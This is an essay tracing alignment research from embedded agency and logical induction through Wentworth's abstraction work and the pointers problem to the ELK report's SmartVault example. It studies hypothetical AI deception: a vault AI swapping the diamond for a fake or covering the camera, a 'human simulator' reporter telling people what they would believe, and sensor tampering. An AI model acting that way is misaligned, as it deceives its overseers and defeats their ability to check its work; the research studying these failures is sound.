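A learning problem is realizable if the learner's prior gives some probability to the environment it is actually in. Alexei can meet this condition by considering every possible game, but Emmy can't, because a complete model of her world would include a complete model of her, which would already be as big as she is.

Bayesian learning still offers one guarantee without realizability. Let $\pi(h)$ be the prior probability of hypothesis $h$, and $h(e)$ the probability that $h$ gave to the evidence $e$. The learner's own probability for $e$ is a weighted sum over all its hypotheses, so it is at least $\pi(h)\,h(e)$. Taking logarithms gives

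$$-\ln P(e)\;\le\;-\ln h(e)+\ln\frac{1}{\pi(h)}.$$

The learner's total loss exceeds that of $h$ by at most $\ln(1/\pi(h))$, however long the learner runs and even if every hypothesis is false. If $h$ started with a probability of one in a thousand, this bound is about 6.9, which is the loss from three predictions that each gave the correct bit a 10 per cent chance.

It covers only predictions, however. Demski and Garrabrant warn that without realizability, a learner's beliefs may oscillate forever, its probabilities may be miscalibrated, and its estimates of averages may be arbitrarily bad. Beliefs can oscillate, for example, when a coin is fair but the learner considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads three quarters of the time or one quarter of the time. Each head triples the odds that the coin favours heads, and each tail divides them by three. If the odds start even, a lead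 of ten heads makes the learner 59,000 to 1 confident that the coin favours heads. The lead wanders at random, so sooner or later tails will be ten ahead, and the learner will be just as confident that the coin favours tails.

They also list bad estimates of latent variables and wrong causal structure, two failures that matter more for goals about the world. A latent variable is a quantity the learner infers but never observes, such as the temperature of a room. Suppose the thermostat agent's thermometer hangs above a radiator and always reads three degrees too high, and none of the agent's hypotheses allows for this. The agent can predict the next reading almost perfectly and still hold the room at 17 °C, believing it is 20. More readings will only make it more confident. Or suppose none of its hypotheses includes the weather. It may notice that people wear jumpers when the radiator is on,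 conclude that jumpers turn on radiators, and try to heat the room by handing out jumpers.

Yudkowsky's AIXI-atomic had the same problem on a larger scale. It predicted well but looked for diamond in a universe that does not exist. Finding the variable for "diamond" or "temperature" in a model is therefore not enough, because the agent's estimate of that variable may be wrong even when its predictions are good.

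Little is known about how well AIXI would act without realizability. Demski and Garrabrant mention two optimality results, both of which assume realizability. AIXI gets the highest possible expected reward if the environment is drawn from its own prior, but this is close to AIXI's definition. A version that randomizes some of its actions eventually does as well as possible in any environment that behaves like a program with access to coin flips.

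Demski and Garrabrant wanted a theory of belief for Emmy with foundations as strong as those Alexei has. In the comments on *Embedded World-Models* (2018), one reader doubted that such a theory could exist. The reader argued that an ideal theory typically tells an agent to search through all practical strategies and follow the best, but that this search is not itself a practical strategy. Anything an agent can do is already part of one of those strategies, so the theory describes only the extra advantage of doing what no agent can. On this view, a good chess player does not "approximate" the rule of consulting all possible chess players.

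Another reader replied that searching every line of play in chess is also impossible, yet searching a few moves ahead and then estimating who is winning works decently. This is a fair example of an ideal that guided engineers. The objector answered that the same ideal can be described in many ways, and that one cannot tell from the ideal which description will still work when cut short. If so, a theory for embedded agents would have to include the agents' limits from the start, which is roughly what Demski and Garrabrant were asking for.

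### A map inside its territory

The world is hard for an agent to model because of its size, and also because it can change in response to the model. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone drawing a map of a road that is still under construction. The builders will see the map and build the road differently, so no map she draws can be right. The same problem arises in rock-paper-scissors if both players want to win and each can predict the other better than chance.

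Game theorists avoid the paradox with a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, each player chooses each move with probability one third. But this assumes the players already know what their world is like. Players who must learn about each other need a prior that gives nonzero probability to the other's real behaviour. Game theorists call this a grain of truth. If each player tries to predict the other by simulating it, the simulations never end.

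Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano proposed a solution in 2015, the reflective oracle. Alan Turing had studied imaginary machines with an oracle, a device that answers questions no ordinary program can settle, such as whether a given program will ever stop. Such a machine normally cannot answer these questions about machines of its own type. A reflective oracle can answer questions about programs that consult it, because it may answer at random when a definite answer would cause a contradiction.

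For example, a program might ask the oracle whether the program itself is more likely than not to print 1, and then do the opposite. If the oracle always said yes, the program would always print 0 and the answer would be wrong. Always saying no fails in the same way. So the oracle says yes half the time. The program then prints 1 with probability exactly one half, the borderline case where the oracle may answer at random.

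Reflective oracles let a player treat other players as ordinary parts of the environment. Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used them in 2016 to solve the grain of truth problem. MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016) calls them a step in the right direction for naturalized induction, since they need no special boundary between agent and environment. But the agents still need unlimited computing power, so they know every consequence of their beliefs.

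Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, drops that assumption. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no computable set of probabilities can be consistent with all the consequences of a rich enough mathematical theory. A learner that starts with computable probabilities and updates on each new proof therefore has no correct hypothesis, and its beliefs swing back and forth like those about the coin.

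In 2015 MIRI's researchers had divided the problem of logical uncertainty in two. First, probabilities should be consistent with known logical relations, so the probabilities of "this program outputs 3" and "this program outputs 7" should never add up to more than 1. Second, probabilities should reflect observed patterns, so someone who has seen enough digits of $\pi$ should expect 3s and 8s to be equally common, even without a proof. The researchers had an algorithm for each requirement, but the two algorithms seemed incompatible.

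Garrabrant met both requirements with an algorithm modeled on a stock market. A share in a mathematical sentence pays one dollar if the sentence is true, and its price is the sentence's probability. The algorithm sets prices so that no trader with a quickly computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited sum. Suppose the price of "this digit of $\pi$ is a 3" stayed at 20 cents for later and later digits. If a tenth of the digits are 3s, a trader could sell a share for each digit and make an average of 10 cents per share. To prevent this, the algorithm must move the price toward 10 cents. According to MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017), logical induction was also surprisingly useful for problems about agents that trust their own future reasoning.

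Neither result helps an agent in an ontological crisis. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to sentences in a language that its designer has fixed in advance, and a reflective oracle answers questions about programs. An agent with both could still be unable to tell which part of its quantum model corresponds to temperature.

### Values at the higher levels

Demski and Garrabrant discuss ontological crises in two short paragraphs near the end of their discussion of world-models. Their example agent, Emmy, is too small to track every atom, so she needs a high-level model of things like tables and chairs, and she needs to relate it to more detailed models. They compare this to having several Bayesian networks that describe the world with different accuracy. Because her processing power is limited, Emmy has to use the less accurate networks most of the time and decide when to switch.

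Models at different levels do not line up perfectly, and they may contradict each other. Sometimes this is harmless because the high-level model is a known approximation. At other times, one of the models needs revising. Standard probability theory offers little help in telling these cases apart.

This matters for ontological crises. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that everything humans value exists only in high-level models. People can keep their values through a revolution in physics because those values were never defined in terms of physics. A thermostat agent could keep its goal in the same way if "temperature" were part of a higher-level model.

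Dai had said something similar about humans in 2012 and asked when it would stop working. The argument shows that a goal can remain defined, but the agent still has to work out what its new physics implies for the upper level before it can tell which actions will warm the room. One commenter on the forum version proposed that an agent could keep the model its values were defined in and add others alongside it. The agent would still need something like de Blanc's map $\phi$ to carry predictions from the new model to the old.

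The paper adds in a footnote that a further goal is to explain what happens to values if the high level itself changes radically, but it offers no account of this. Dai's hardest cases are of this kind, because if people could merge into group minds, the category "person" would become hard to apply whatever happened to physics. De Blanc's corridor is a small example too, since its only level is the one that changes.

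### What MIRI's researchers published

MIRI's list of its publications has 52 titles under the years 2014 to 2018. Sorting them by main subject, and using the topics in MIRI's annual reviews where those cover a paper, gives roughly this division:

| Main subject | Titles |
|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and reflective oracles | 13 |
| Decision theory, including cooperation between programs | 8 |
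| Reflection and self-trust | 6 |
| Ontology identification | 1 |
| Everything else, including agendas, value learning and forecasting | 24 |

The only title under ontology identification is Soares's paper on world-models, which also covers naturalized induction. Some borderline papers could move between the other rows, and three of the thirteen titles in the top row are versions of logical induction. The last row also includes relevant work, such as both research agendas and *The Value Learning Problem*. But however the papers were sorted, ontology identification would still have far fewer titles than the other rows.

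MIRI's scores for its own progress are harder to use. On a scale from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"), MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* gives world-models a 5 for both 2015 and 2016 and a 2 for 2017, while decision theory gets a 3 in all three years. But each score mainly reflects the year's most important result, and in world-models those results concerned logical uncertainty. The document names multi-level models and ontological crises as central problems, but none of its three examples of recent work is about either. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) lowers the score for world-models to 1 and also lists no result on either problem.

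The funder Open Philanthropy commissioned reviews from eight academics and concluded that MIRI had made "relatively limited progress" on the Agent Foundations agenda. But the reviewers had looked at preliminary results that led to logical induction, and MIRI (2016) reported that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson considered the finished paper important.

In a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2017) listed "ontology merging" among its recent subjects, as a possible approach to ontological crises. By then MIRI had begun to keep many of its results private, and the private share in 2018 was larger than Garrabrant had expected. So although MIRI published very little on ontological crises, its researchers may have kept thinking about them.

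In October 2016, Soares still included "identifying the referents of goals in realistic world-models" among five big open problems, and said that logical induction was serious progress on "two (maybe three)" of them. He did not say which, but in its review of that year MIRI credited logical induction with advances in logical uncertainty and in reasoning about smarter agents.

The imbalance came partly from MIRI's priorities. In 2015 it gave low priority to value learning, which then included multi-level models. In 2017 it cut back the machine-learning agenda, which included the sandwich problem, because that work had seemed less tractable and the researchers on it had moved to other projects.

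The problems also differed in how easy it was to check an answer. Taylor described MIRI's method as breaking off parts of a hard philosophical problem and formalizing them. In logical uncertainty, researchers could agree in advance on how a good algorithm should handle the digits of $\pi$, then look for one that did so. Ontology identification had few such tests. Even in a corridor of five squares, the old goal did not determine where the agent should stand.

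## 2019–2020: abstraction proposed as the key to embedded agency

Demski and Garrabrant had listed ontological crises among many problems of embedded agency. In *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* (2019), John Wentworth argued that these problems mostly reduce to problems of abstraction, and that solving abstraction would probably make the other solutions "just drop out naturally". He was explaining an intuition and did not try to prove it.

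### What a map leaves out

Wentworth's examples of abstraction range from electronics to everyday conversation. An engineer treats a patch of transistors as a logic gate and counts both 0.01 and 0.02 volts as zero. Someone who tells a friend he is going to play tennis leaves out the court, the racket and the position of every molecule, but the friend still knows roughly what he will be doing.

Most such abstractions are fuzzy. Noise in the wires occasionally makes the gate give the wrong output, and whether a game counts as tennis can be a matter of degree. Statistical mechanics, the physics of gases and other large collections of particles, was the only field Wentworth knew of that measured abstraction without requiring sharp boundaries. He thought the physicist E. T. Jaynes had given it foundations that would generalize.

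Wentworth starts from the limited size of an embedded agent's world-model, a map that has to fit inside the territory it describes. A paper map of New York has no room for every atom in the streets. A territory with enough symmetry might compress perfectly, but real ones hardly ever do, so the map has to leave something out. The map is useful only if it still gives reliable answers to some questions, which Wentworth calls queries. An embedded agent therefore cannot avoid abstraction, although Yudkowsky's diamond maximizer could, because it has unlimited computing power.

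The problems of world-models then become questions about which queries a map can answer and how to translate a query from one map to another. *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* lists six:

| Given | To find | For example |
|---|---|---|
| A process that makes maps | The queries its maps answer reliably | What a street map is good for, judging by how the cartographer works |
| How a map corresponds to its territory | A translation of queries in both directions | "How far is Times Square from the Met?" becomes a distance between two symbols and a scale |
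| A territory | The kinds of query that a much smaller map could answer | Trees are alike enough that bark and branches predict leaves |
| A territory and a class of queries | The map that leaves out most and still answers them | A driver's map with no building facades |
| A map and the queries it answers | The territories it might represent | Which towns would fit this street plan |
| Several maps that answer different queries | A consistent way to use them together | A builder needs a street map and a water-main map to decide where to dig |

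Wentworth says that these questions directly address several items on Demski and Garrabrant's list, including the grain of truth problem, multi-level models and ontological crises. He doesn't say which question addresses which problem, but the builder with two maps is fairly clearly a case of multi-level models. Ontological crises come up again when he discusses agents that improve their own map-making. There he asks de Blanc's question about maps instead of ontologies. If an agent's goals are represented on an old, less reliable map, can we safely translate them to the new one, and did they ever make sense in the territory?

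The change of vocabulary helps a little with the thermostat. If its goal is the query "how warm is the room?", the quantum model only needs to answer that query, not contain a list of atoms. But the table's second question applies only if somebody already understands how the map corresponds to the territory, and an agent in an ontological crisis has nobody to explain its old map. A theory of which queries can still be answered after a change of map also would not settle what "the third square" meant in de Blanc's corridor, because the five-square map answers the query perfectly on either reading.

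### Maps that change the territory

Wentworth considered self-reference the biggest barrier to a theory of embedded world-models. Demski and Garrabrant's example was a map of an unfinished road. A traffic map can similarly be made wrong by how people respond to it. A saboteur could close whichever roads it shows as clear, or everyone could follow its advice and cause congestion. Suppose 1,000 drivers choose between two routes, each of which takes 10 minutes plus another minute for every 100 drivers on it. If the map sends everyone down the first route, its advice is wrong, because that route takes 20 minutes and the empty one takes 10. If the map picks a route at random for each driver, both take about 15 minutes and nobody would gain much by switching. However, randomizing does not help against a saboteur who waits to see the published map.

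Wentworth thought that maps which contain themselves have a natural use for randomness, as players of rock-paper-scissors do. But it was unclear what the objective should be in the map's case. He expected a theory of ordinary maps to answer this, and he gave that as a major reason for studying abstraction before self-reference.

He also wanted the theory to be computable, with no oracles and no existence proofs that don't show how to construct the thing. This rules out reflective oracles as a final answer. In *Cartographic Processes*, a follow-up from the same month, he included everything that goes into making a map, such as the surveyors, their equipment and the streets themselves. Accurate maps do not appear spontaneously, so a chain of causes always leads from the territory to the map. An agent that wanted to help people would have to recognize such chains, because humans, among other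 things, make maps.

### Decision theory on a map

An agent can predict what would happen if it dropped an apple on the table only by using its map, because the map supplies the probabilities in its expected utility. Wentworth therefore sets three requirements for a theory of abstraction. Both map and territory should be causal models, in which one can set a variable directly and work out the effects. A counterfactual on the map should correspond to one in the territory. The agent should also be able to tell which parts of the map represent its own computations.

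From this he concluded that new decision theories depend on a theory of abstraction, but not vice versa. For instance, how an agent should treat copies of itself is a question in decision theory. Some answers might bring more utility than others, but researchers could study abstraction without an answer and add one later.

It is less clear that the order works, because the second requirement assumes that counterfactuals in the territory are already defined. In the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, one can set the output of a single run by hand or set the output of the program, which changes both runs. Both are legitimate interventions on a causal model, and Soares and Fallenstein regarded the problem of choosing between them as unsolved. A map that preserved both interventions would not settle which one to use. Abstraction may well be a prerequisite for a decision theory that fits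 inside a small agent, but it does not solve this problem.

### Demski's objections

Demski replied in the comments on *Embedded Agency via Abstraction*. He thought the abstraction approach was valuable, but doubted that a theory of ordinary maps would apply to maps that are part of the territory they describe.

One of his reasons was that much of a map's usefulness comes from its effects on the territory, so its maker has to take them into account or risk a catastrophic self-fulfilling prophecy. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail can start the run that ruins it, and someone who judged the forecast only by its accuracy would rate it as perfect. A standard of accuracy designed for maps that don't affect the territory would therefore reward some maps that become accurate by causing damage, much as a reward signal gives an agent a reason to tamper with its sensors.

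Demski was more worried that self-reference might change what kind of thing a belief is. If beliefs do not affect the world, it is reasonable to treat statements as true or false. But a statement about the agent's own predictions may have no stable truth value, which is why reflective oracles sometimes answer at random. This randomness does not express ignorance of anything, unlike the probability that a coin lands heads, which expresses ignorance of the coin. Demski suspected that these are fundamentally different things with the same name. He added that the same might be true of abstraction, and that considering self-reference from the start would rule out tempting simplifications.

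Wentworth agreed that this was the right problem but was more confident that the answer would look like probability. He thought somebody would find an interpretation that covered both kinds of randomness, and that the key was throwing away information. His example was rolling two dice, looking at them, and then forgetting their sum while remembering as much else as possible.

Suppose the dice show 3 and 5. One commenter suggested replacing this memory with a list of eleven pairs, one for each possible sum from 2 to 12, in which one pair is the real roll and the other ten are chosen at random. Someone who reads the list later gives each pair the ordinary probability of its sum, such as 1/36 for a pair of ones and 5/36 for the 3 and 5. She learns nothing about the sum, but the list narrows 36 possible rolls to 11, and no other method keeps more information. The ten false pairs must be random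 because if they always came from a standard list, a pair that differed from that list would have to be the real roll. Wentworth said that this matched his own answer. It shows that forgetting can require an agent to randomize its beliefs even when nobody is playing a game against it. This gives some support to his hope, but it does not address Demski's self-defeating statements.

They also disagreed about what an agent is. Wentworth pictured the universe as a huge circuit and an agent as one finite piece of it that takes in information, calculates, and makes a single choice. Demski preferred to think of a flow through a fluid. He argued that an agent with limited time to think cannot expect to get any particular decision right, so a theory can only describe how the agent improves, as logical induction does for beliefs. He also thought the danger from AI was mostly a failure of robust delegation,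 which takes place over time. Wentworth accepted much of this but thought the simpler case had to come first. He pointed out that people could tell that cats have goals, and what some of those goals are, long before anyone had heard of evolution. Demski answered that researchers had already studied the simple case far more, and that the easy discoveries were more likely to be in the other direction. He still encouraged Wentworth to continue if he was making progress.

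Another commenter pointed to research on games with hidden information, where finding a near-optimal abstraction of a game typically takes at least as much computation as solving the game. If this holds in general, an agent that needs abstractions because it is small may be too small to find the best ones.

### Information that is relevant far away

Wentworth's original definition required an abstraction to answer only "some" queries, so anything could count as an abstraction of anything if one chose the queries to suit it. A brick from a demolished building in New York, for example, would count as an abstraction of the city because it answers a question about that building. In 2020 he therefore looked for a class of queries that nobody would have to pick by hand, and settled on queries about things far away.

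Let $X$ be the part of the world to summarize, $Z$ its immediate surroundings, and $Y$ anything further off. Whatever influence $X$ has on $Y$ passes through $Z$, which is noisy, and the noise wipes out most of the detail. An abstraction of $X$ is a summary $f(X)$ that keeps what gets through:

$$P(Y\mid X)=P(Y\mid f(X))\quad\text{for every } Y \text{ outside } X \text{ and } Z.$$

Someone who knows the summary can learn nothing more about distant things from the remaining details of $X$. For example, an astronomer calculating the sun's path can treat other stars as points, because only their total mass, momentum and centre of mass matter at that distance.

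For example, suppose a box holds two molecules, each slow (0) or fast (1). One, chosen at random, hits the wall and warms it if the molecule is fast. A thermometer on the far side reports whether the wall is warm and is right 90 per cent of the time. Here $X$ is the pair of speeds, $Z$ is whether the wall is warm, and $Y$ is the reading.

| Left molecule | Right molecule | $f(X)$ = number of fast molecules | Probability that the thermometer reads "warm" |
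|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.9 |

The middle rows have the same probability, so the number of fast molecules is enough to predict the thermometer reading. A hundred such molecules have about $10^{30}$ possible arrangements, but the number of fast ones can take only 101 values. This number is not enough to predict nearby measurements, since a detector at the left end of the box could distinguish the second row from the third.

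For a system with many parts, each with its own summary, Wentworth restates the condition. If the parts $X_1,\dots,X_n$ are all far from one another, then

$$P\big(X_1,\dots,X_n\mid f_1(X_1),\dots,f_n(X_n)\big)=\prod_i P\big(X_i\mid f_i(X_i)\big).$$

In words, the details of distant parts are independent once the summaries are known. This condition is close to the one that later defined natural latents. He also gives a version for planning. A family driving from San Francisco to Los Angeles can plan its route through Los Angeles without deciding how to leave San Francisco, as long as it knows which highway it will take and roughly when it will arrive. Those two facts are the summary, and any two ways of leaving San Francisco that give the same summary must have the same effects far away.

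The definition gives the thermostat agent a better reason than before to expect temperature in its quantum model. The warmth of the room affects whether butter melts on the table and how much the heating costs, so any accurate model has to account for it. But the agent still can't identify which part of the summary its goal refers to. The light from the window and the noise from the radio also reach distant places, so they belong in the summary too. Taylor and colleagues had the same difficulty with the lamp in their sandwich example. The modeller also has to decide what counts as nearby. Wentworth lets this depend on the application, and distance can be measured in space, in time or along a network of causes.

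### An abstraction called "agent"

Once he had this definition, Wentworth went back to the copies he had set aside. Calling a running program an agent is already an abstraction, because it ignores the program's loops and function calls and keeps only the claim that its output maximizes some objective, given its input. *Motivating Abstraction-First Decision Theory* (2020) asks when this abstraction is valid.

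Suppose that two copies of a program run in the same environment. If one copy is treated as an agent, the details left out of its summary are also present in the other copy. The two sets of details are then not independent given the summaries, so the abstraction fails. Treating both copies as a single agent can work, as long as the pair maximizes something. The pair then makes one choice, which in the prisoner's dilemma would be to cooperate. Functional decision theory, which MIRI's researchers had developed, reaches a similar conclusion by having each copy act as if it were choosing for both. Wentworth wanted to reach this conclusion by describing the system, without first deciding what an agent ought to do.

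A reader asked whether two stars that happened to be identical would spoil an astronomer's calculations. Wentworth said they would not, comparing them to two unlinked dice that land on the same number. The problem is systematic correlation. If an astronomer could predict flares on one star from flares on another, the point-mass summaries would leave out information she needed.

He admitted two "glaring" holes. First, the outcome of the prisoner's dilemma depends only on the two programs' outputs, so it is unclear why anybody, including the agents, should care whether their internal details are correlated. He had only a vague answer, and called it "kind of embarrassing" that the approach looked promising mainly because it resembled other things that work. Second, two unrelated programs might come to compute the same function, as unrelated species evolve similar wings. Their internal details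 would then be independent, so a box around one of them would be valid even though their choices always matched. On this he deferred to Demski, who had argued that decision theory should deal with choices that match for a reason.

One commenter raised the more basic difficulty that a decision problem is stated in terms of what "you" should do, so it already assumes someone who can choose. A description of particles or circuits includes no such person, and the commenter said it might be impossible to derive a decision problem from one. Wentworth replied that this first-person element was largely what he had been trying to remove.

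So Wentworth did return to decision theory within a year, but he used it for a different purpose. In MIRI's agenda, decision theory was supposed to define what "best" means and find the best action. Wentworth instead fixed the meaning of "best" in advance, as part of the agent abstraction, and asked when a system fits that abstraction. He considered this an advantage because other approaches have trouble deciding which notion of optimality to use. Demski and Garrabrant's agent that takes five dollars when it could have ten would not fit, but the test does not supply the counterfactuals that a better agent would need. Decision theory was also a small part of his programme. *Abstraction 2020* lists 26 posts, and only this one has decision theory in its title.

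### The pointers problem

Later in 2020, Wentworth addressed goals directly in *The Pointers Problem*, which begins with an AI that tries to learn what a person wants by showing her pictures of possible worlds and asking her to rank them. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country that seldom makes the news. She doesn't notice it in the pictures, so she ranks that world as high as the others. When pictures of other worlds do show mass graves, she ranks those worlds low, and the AI may conclude that she prefers genocides to go unreported.

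The AI can't always fix this by pursuing what she values instead of her estimate of it, because what she values may not exist. Suppose she wants ghosts to be happy, and believing that they are isn't enough for her. If there are no ghosts, the AI has nothing to make happy. Her values are defined inside her model of the world, and the question of whether they are "actually" satisfied may have no meaning outside it.

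To make this precise, Wentworth replaces the human with an idealized agent that has a causal model with variables $X$ and maximizes the expectation of a utility function $u(X)$. Most of the variables are latent. The agent infers the things it cares about, such as trees, cars and other people, from the light that reaches its eyes. It may never learn the true values of these variables. For example, someone may hope that a friend who disappeared ten years ago has had a happy life, but never find out.

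A person may also value things she never thinks about, which Wentworth explains with an idea from programming. A program can represent an infinite list by storing a rule that generates it and computing only the entries it needs. A world-model can do the same. If utility is a sum $\sum_i f(X_i)$ and a decision affects only $X_3$, the agent only has to compare $f(X_3)$ under each option. So a person can value the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai without ever estimating it.

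The AI has its own model, with different variables $X'$. It could choose actions $a$ by either of two scores:

$$E_{\text{human}}[\,u(X)\mid a\,]\qquad\text{or}\qquad E_{\text{AI}}[\,u(g(X'))\mid a\,].$$

The first is well defined, but it relies on the human's predictions, which may be wrong. The second uses the AI's better predictions, but needs a function $g$ that turns the AI's variables into the human's. The pointers problem is to find $g$, determine which latent variables it exists for, and specify what makes a candidate correct. Wentworth called it the main conceptual barrier to aligning AI that does more than imitate people.

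He argues that several methods that might seem to avoid the problem would fail. If the AI described its possible actions and let people rank them, people could not foresee all the consequences, and some actions would not fit their world-models at all. A premodern person, for example, could hardly have ranked proposals for genetic engineering. Inferring values from behaviour would also fail, because behaviour depends only on people's estimates of things they can affect, so the AI could not learn from it what they value about the stranger in Mumbai. Better engineering of the AI's own model would not be enough either, because its designers cannot choose the human's model.

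Wentworth saw some hope of solving the pointers problem. Ghosts and perpetual motion machines probably correspond to nothing in the world, but trees form a repeating pattern that even an alien could notice, and looking at one tree helps to predict the next. His theory of abstraction bears on the problem because, if a human's latent variables are mostly summaries of information relevant at a distance, another model that predicts the same distant things is likely to contain them too.

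A commenter thought that a very capable AI would solve the problem on its own, because it would understand what people mean by their words. Wentworth answered that understanding is not enough. If he promised to push a button in exchange for a fusion generator design, an AI trained to get the button pushed might know exactly what he wanted and still give him a design with side effects he was unlikely to notice in time. The commenter replied that this was a separate problem, about motivation. That seems right, since Wentworth had defined the problem as finding which variables correspond, not how to make an AI care about them. Another reader doubted that the AI would understand people's words in the first place, because it might use "generator" for a concept that left out the safety features people take for granted.

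### Ontology identification, six years later

Set beside the problem that Soares and Fallenstein stated in 2014, the pointers problem looks familiar:

| | Ontology identification (2014) | Pointers problem (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | Goals that somebody has stated in some ontology | A utility function on latent variables in a human's world-model |
| Where to look for its terms | A world-model | The environment, another world-model or both |
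| What to find | The goal's ontology within that model | Functions of variables that correspond to the human's latent variables |
| What may be impossible | Some types of world-model may not allow it | Some latent variables may correspond to nothing |
| What else is missing | A method of identification | A definition of "correspond" |

The third row describes the same task in different words, and a solution to either problem would help the thermostat agent. In a review of *The Pointers Problem*, alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy called it "very similar" to de Blanc's ontological crisis and judged the question important but not that novel. Wentworth used causal networks instead of de Blanc's states and transition matrices, and his AI translates somebody else's goal rather than its own. De Blanc's $\phi$ plays the same role as $g$.

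Wentworth defines the goal in the human's world-model rather than the machine's, and this matters more than the change in mathematics. The corridor model didn't record the charging socket that its programmer might have had in mind. The human's whole world-model does include the socket, so the information needed to settle what the programmer meant exists, but nobody can read that model. MIRI's researchers mostly worried that the machine's model would be unreadable, and Soares and Fallenstein could suggest building only agents with suitable models. In the pointers problem, both models may be unreadable, and only the machine's can be redesigned.

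The fourth row also marks a gain, because Wentworth, unlike de Blanc, allows a term to have no counterpart. In discussing the post, he said he expected a general method that would report an error in such cases instead of returning a wrong answer. Demski, who endorsed the post, thought an AI should learn how people would want to handle the discovery that something they valued did not exist, which people have faced before, rather than have researchers decide for them. He also argued that the AI should learn both their values and the prior they would endorse on reflection, since a person has no reason to trust plans based on beliefs she rejects. In *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), he added that an approximately correct value function is almost never good enough, because an AI that optimizes hard will find the places where the function is wrong.

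Kosoy mainly objected that Wentworth's human has a fixed model, although real people learn. She sketched an agent with one permanent, loosely specified ontology in which its rewards are defined. Every hypothesis it considers comes with a map $\iota$ from its own states into that ontology, so the reward for a state $s$ is $r(\iota(s))$. This has the same form as de Blanc's $U\circ\phi$, but her agent never has to search for the map after a crisis, because it does not consider a hypothesis without one. That protects the goal by limiting what the agent can believe, and the permanent ontology has to be loose enough to fit whatever the world turns out to be.

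Wentworth generally credits MIRI's work when he draws on it. *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* is organized around Demski and Garrabrant's list, and *The Pointers Problem* takes its name from Demski's posts, though Wentworth says he is not completely sure that he and Demski mean the same thing. *The Pointers Problem* mentions neither de Blanc nor the 2014 agenda, and Wentworth's later account of writing it suggests that he reached its central idea another way. In the second half of 2020 he was reading economists on why firms exist and how they reward their staff, and noticed that a manager sometimes cannot tell who made a mistake even in hindsight. He then thought of people who pay to have their names engraved on a plaque and launched out of the solar system. They would be upset to learn that their names had been left off, but they might never find out. He concluded that the inputs to a utility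 function could be things that nobody ever observes, and then saw the connection to Demski's pointers.

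## 2021–2026: finding human concepts inside a machine's model

Solving the pointers problem requires finding a function $g$ that translates an AI's variables into a human's. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report published by Christiano's research organization, the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) considered training a neural network to learn $g$ from examples. Christiano had objected in 2015 that the diamond maximizer was a strange way to approach goals about the world, but he was now posing a version of the same problem for models that nobody writes by hand. These models learn by gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, which makes many small adjustments that each reduce the network's errors.

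### The vault

The report's example is also about a diamond, though people only want to protect it from thieves. The diamond sits in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that an AI operates. The AI uses a predictor, which takes recent camera images and a plan for the machinery and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI then looks for plans whose predicted videos look good to people. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might swap the diamond for a convincing fake or block the camera with a picture, as in the sandwich example, and its predicted video would still look perfect.

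To predict that video correctly, the predictor must use information about the swap somewhere in its calculations. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of getting a model to report such information. The obvious approach is to add a reporter, a second network that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train the reporter on simple plans, where they are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers correctly on plans where they are unsure.

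To find out how this could fail, Christiano and his co-authors draw the human's and the machine's models as two Bayesian networks. The human's network has a variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The machine's network may instead have a separate variable for each point in space, recording what is there. An honest reporter would search these points for the diamond and set the human's variable to match. They call this reporter the direct translator, and it computes Wentworth's $g$.

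The reporter could also use only the plan and the videos from the predictor to work out what a person who saw them would believe. They call this reporter the human simulator.

| What the plan leads to | Used in training? | Direct translator: "Is the diamond there?" | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view of the camera | Yes | No | No |
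| A thief takes it and leaves a perfect copy | No | No | Yes |

Both reporters answer every training question correctly, so the training data give no reason to prefer the honest one. If people mislabel even a few videos, the human simulator scores better in training because it copies their mistakes.

This is a problem for Christiano's own 2015 suggestion that an agent could use its perceptions to relearn what a word refers to. The labels fit what is in the room and what an observer would think is there equally well. Similarly, a reporter attached to the thermostat's quantum model might give the room's actual temperature or the temperature that someone reading the thermometer would believe it to be.

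### Two fixes and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues study the problem as a game. A "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter, and a "breaker" describes a possible predictor for which that method would fail. One plausible failure, however unlikely, is enough to reject a proposal, because they want a method that still works when AI is far more capable than people. The failure must be clear-cut, like a missing diamond, rather than a philosophical borderline case.

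One of the builder's ideas is to let a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the video herself. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that the diamond is safe. The operator labels the video correctly because she knows what she did, so a reporter that imitates the observer gets this example wrong.

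The breaker replies with a reporter that checks for all hundred weaknesses. It still uses only the human's network, but it makes inferences as well as anybody could and passes every test a human operator can set. It fails once the AI exploits a fact about transistors that no human knows.

The builder can then try to teach people what the predictor has learned. Ordinary science might need far more computing power than it took to train the predictor, so people might instead adopt whatever network gradient descent finds that predicts best. But that network may contain nothing that people recognize as a diamond or a robber, and then they can use it to predict videos but not to label them.

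Christiano and colleagues used the older term "ontology identification" for the special case of ELK in which the predictor reasons with a probabilistic model that corresponds in some way to the human's, and the main task is to find the correspondence. They were unsure whether this case made up 50 per cent or 5 per cent of the remaining difficulty. Much of the rest would come from predictors that do their own learning or pursue their own goals internally.

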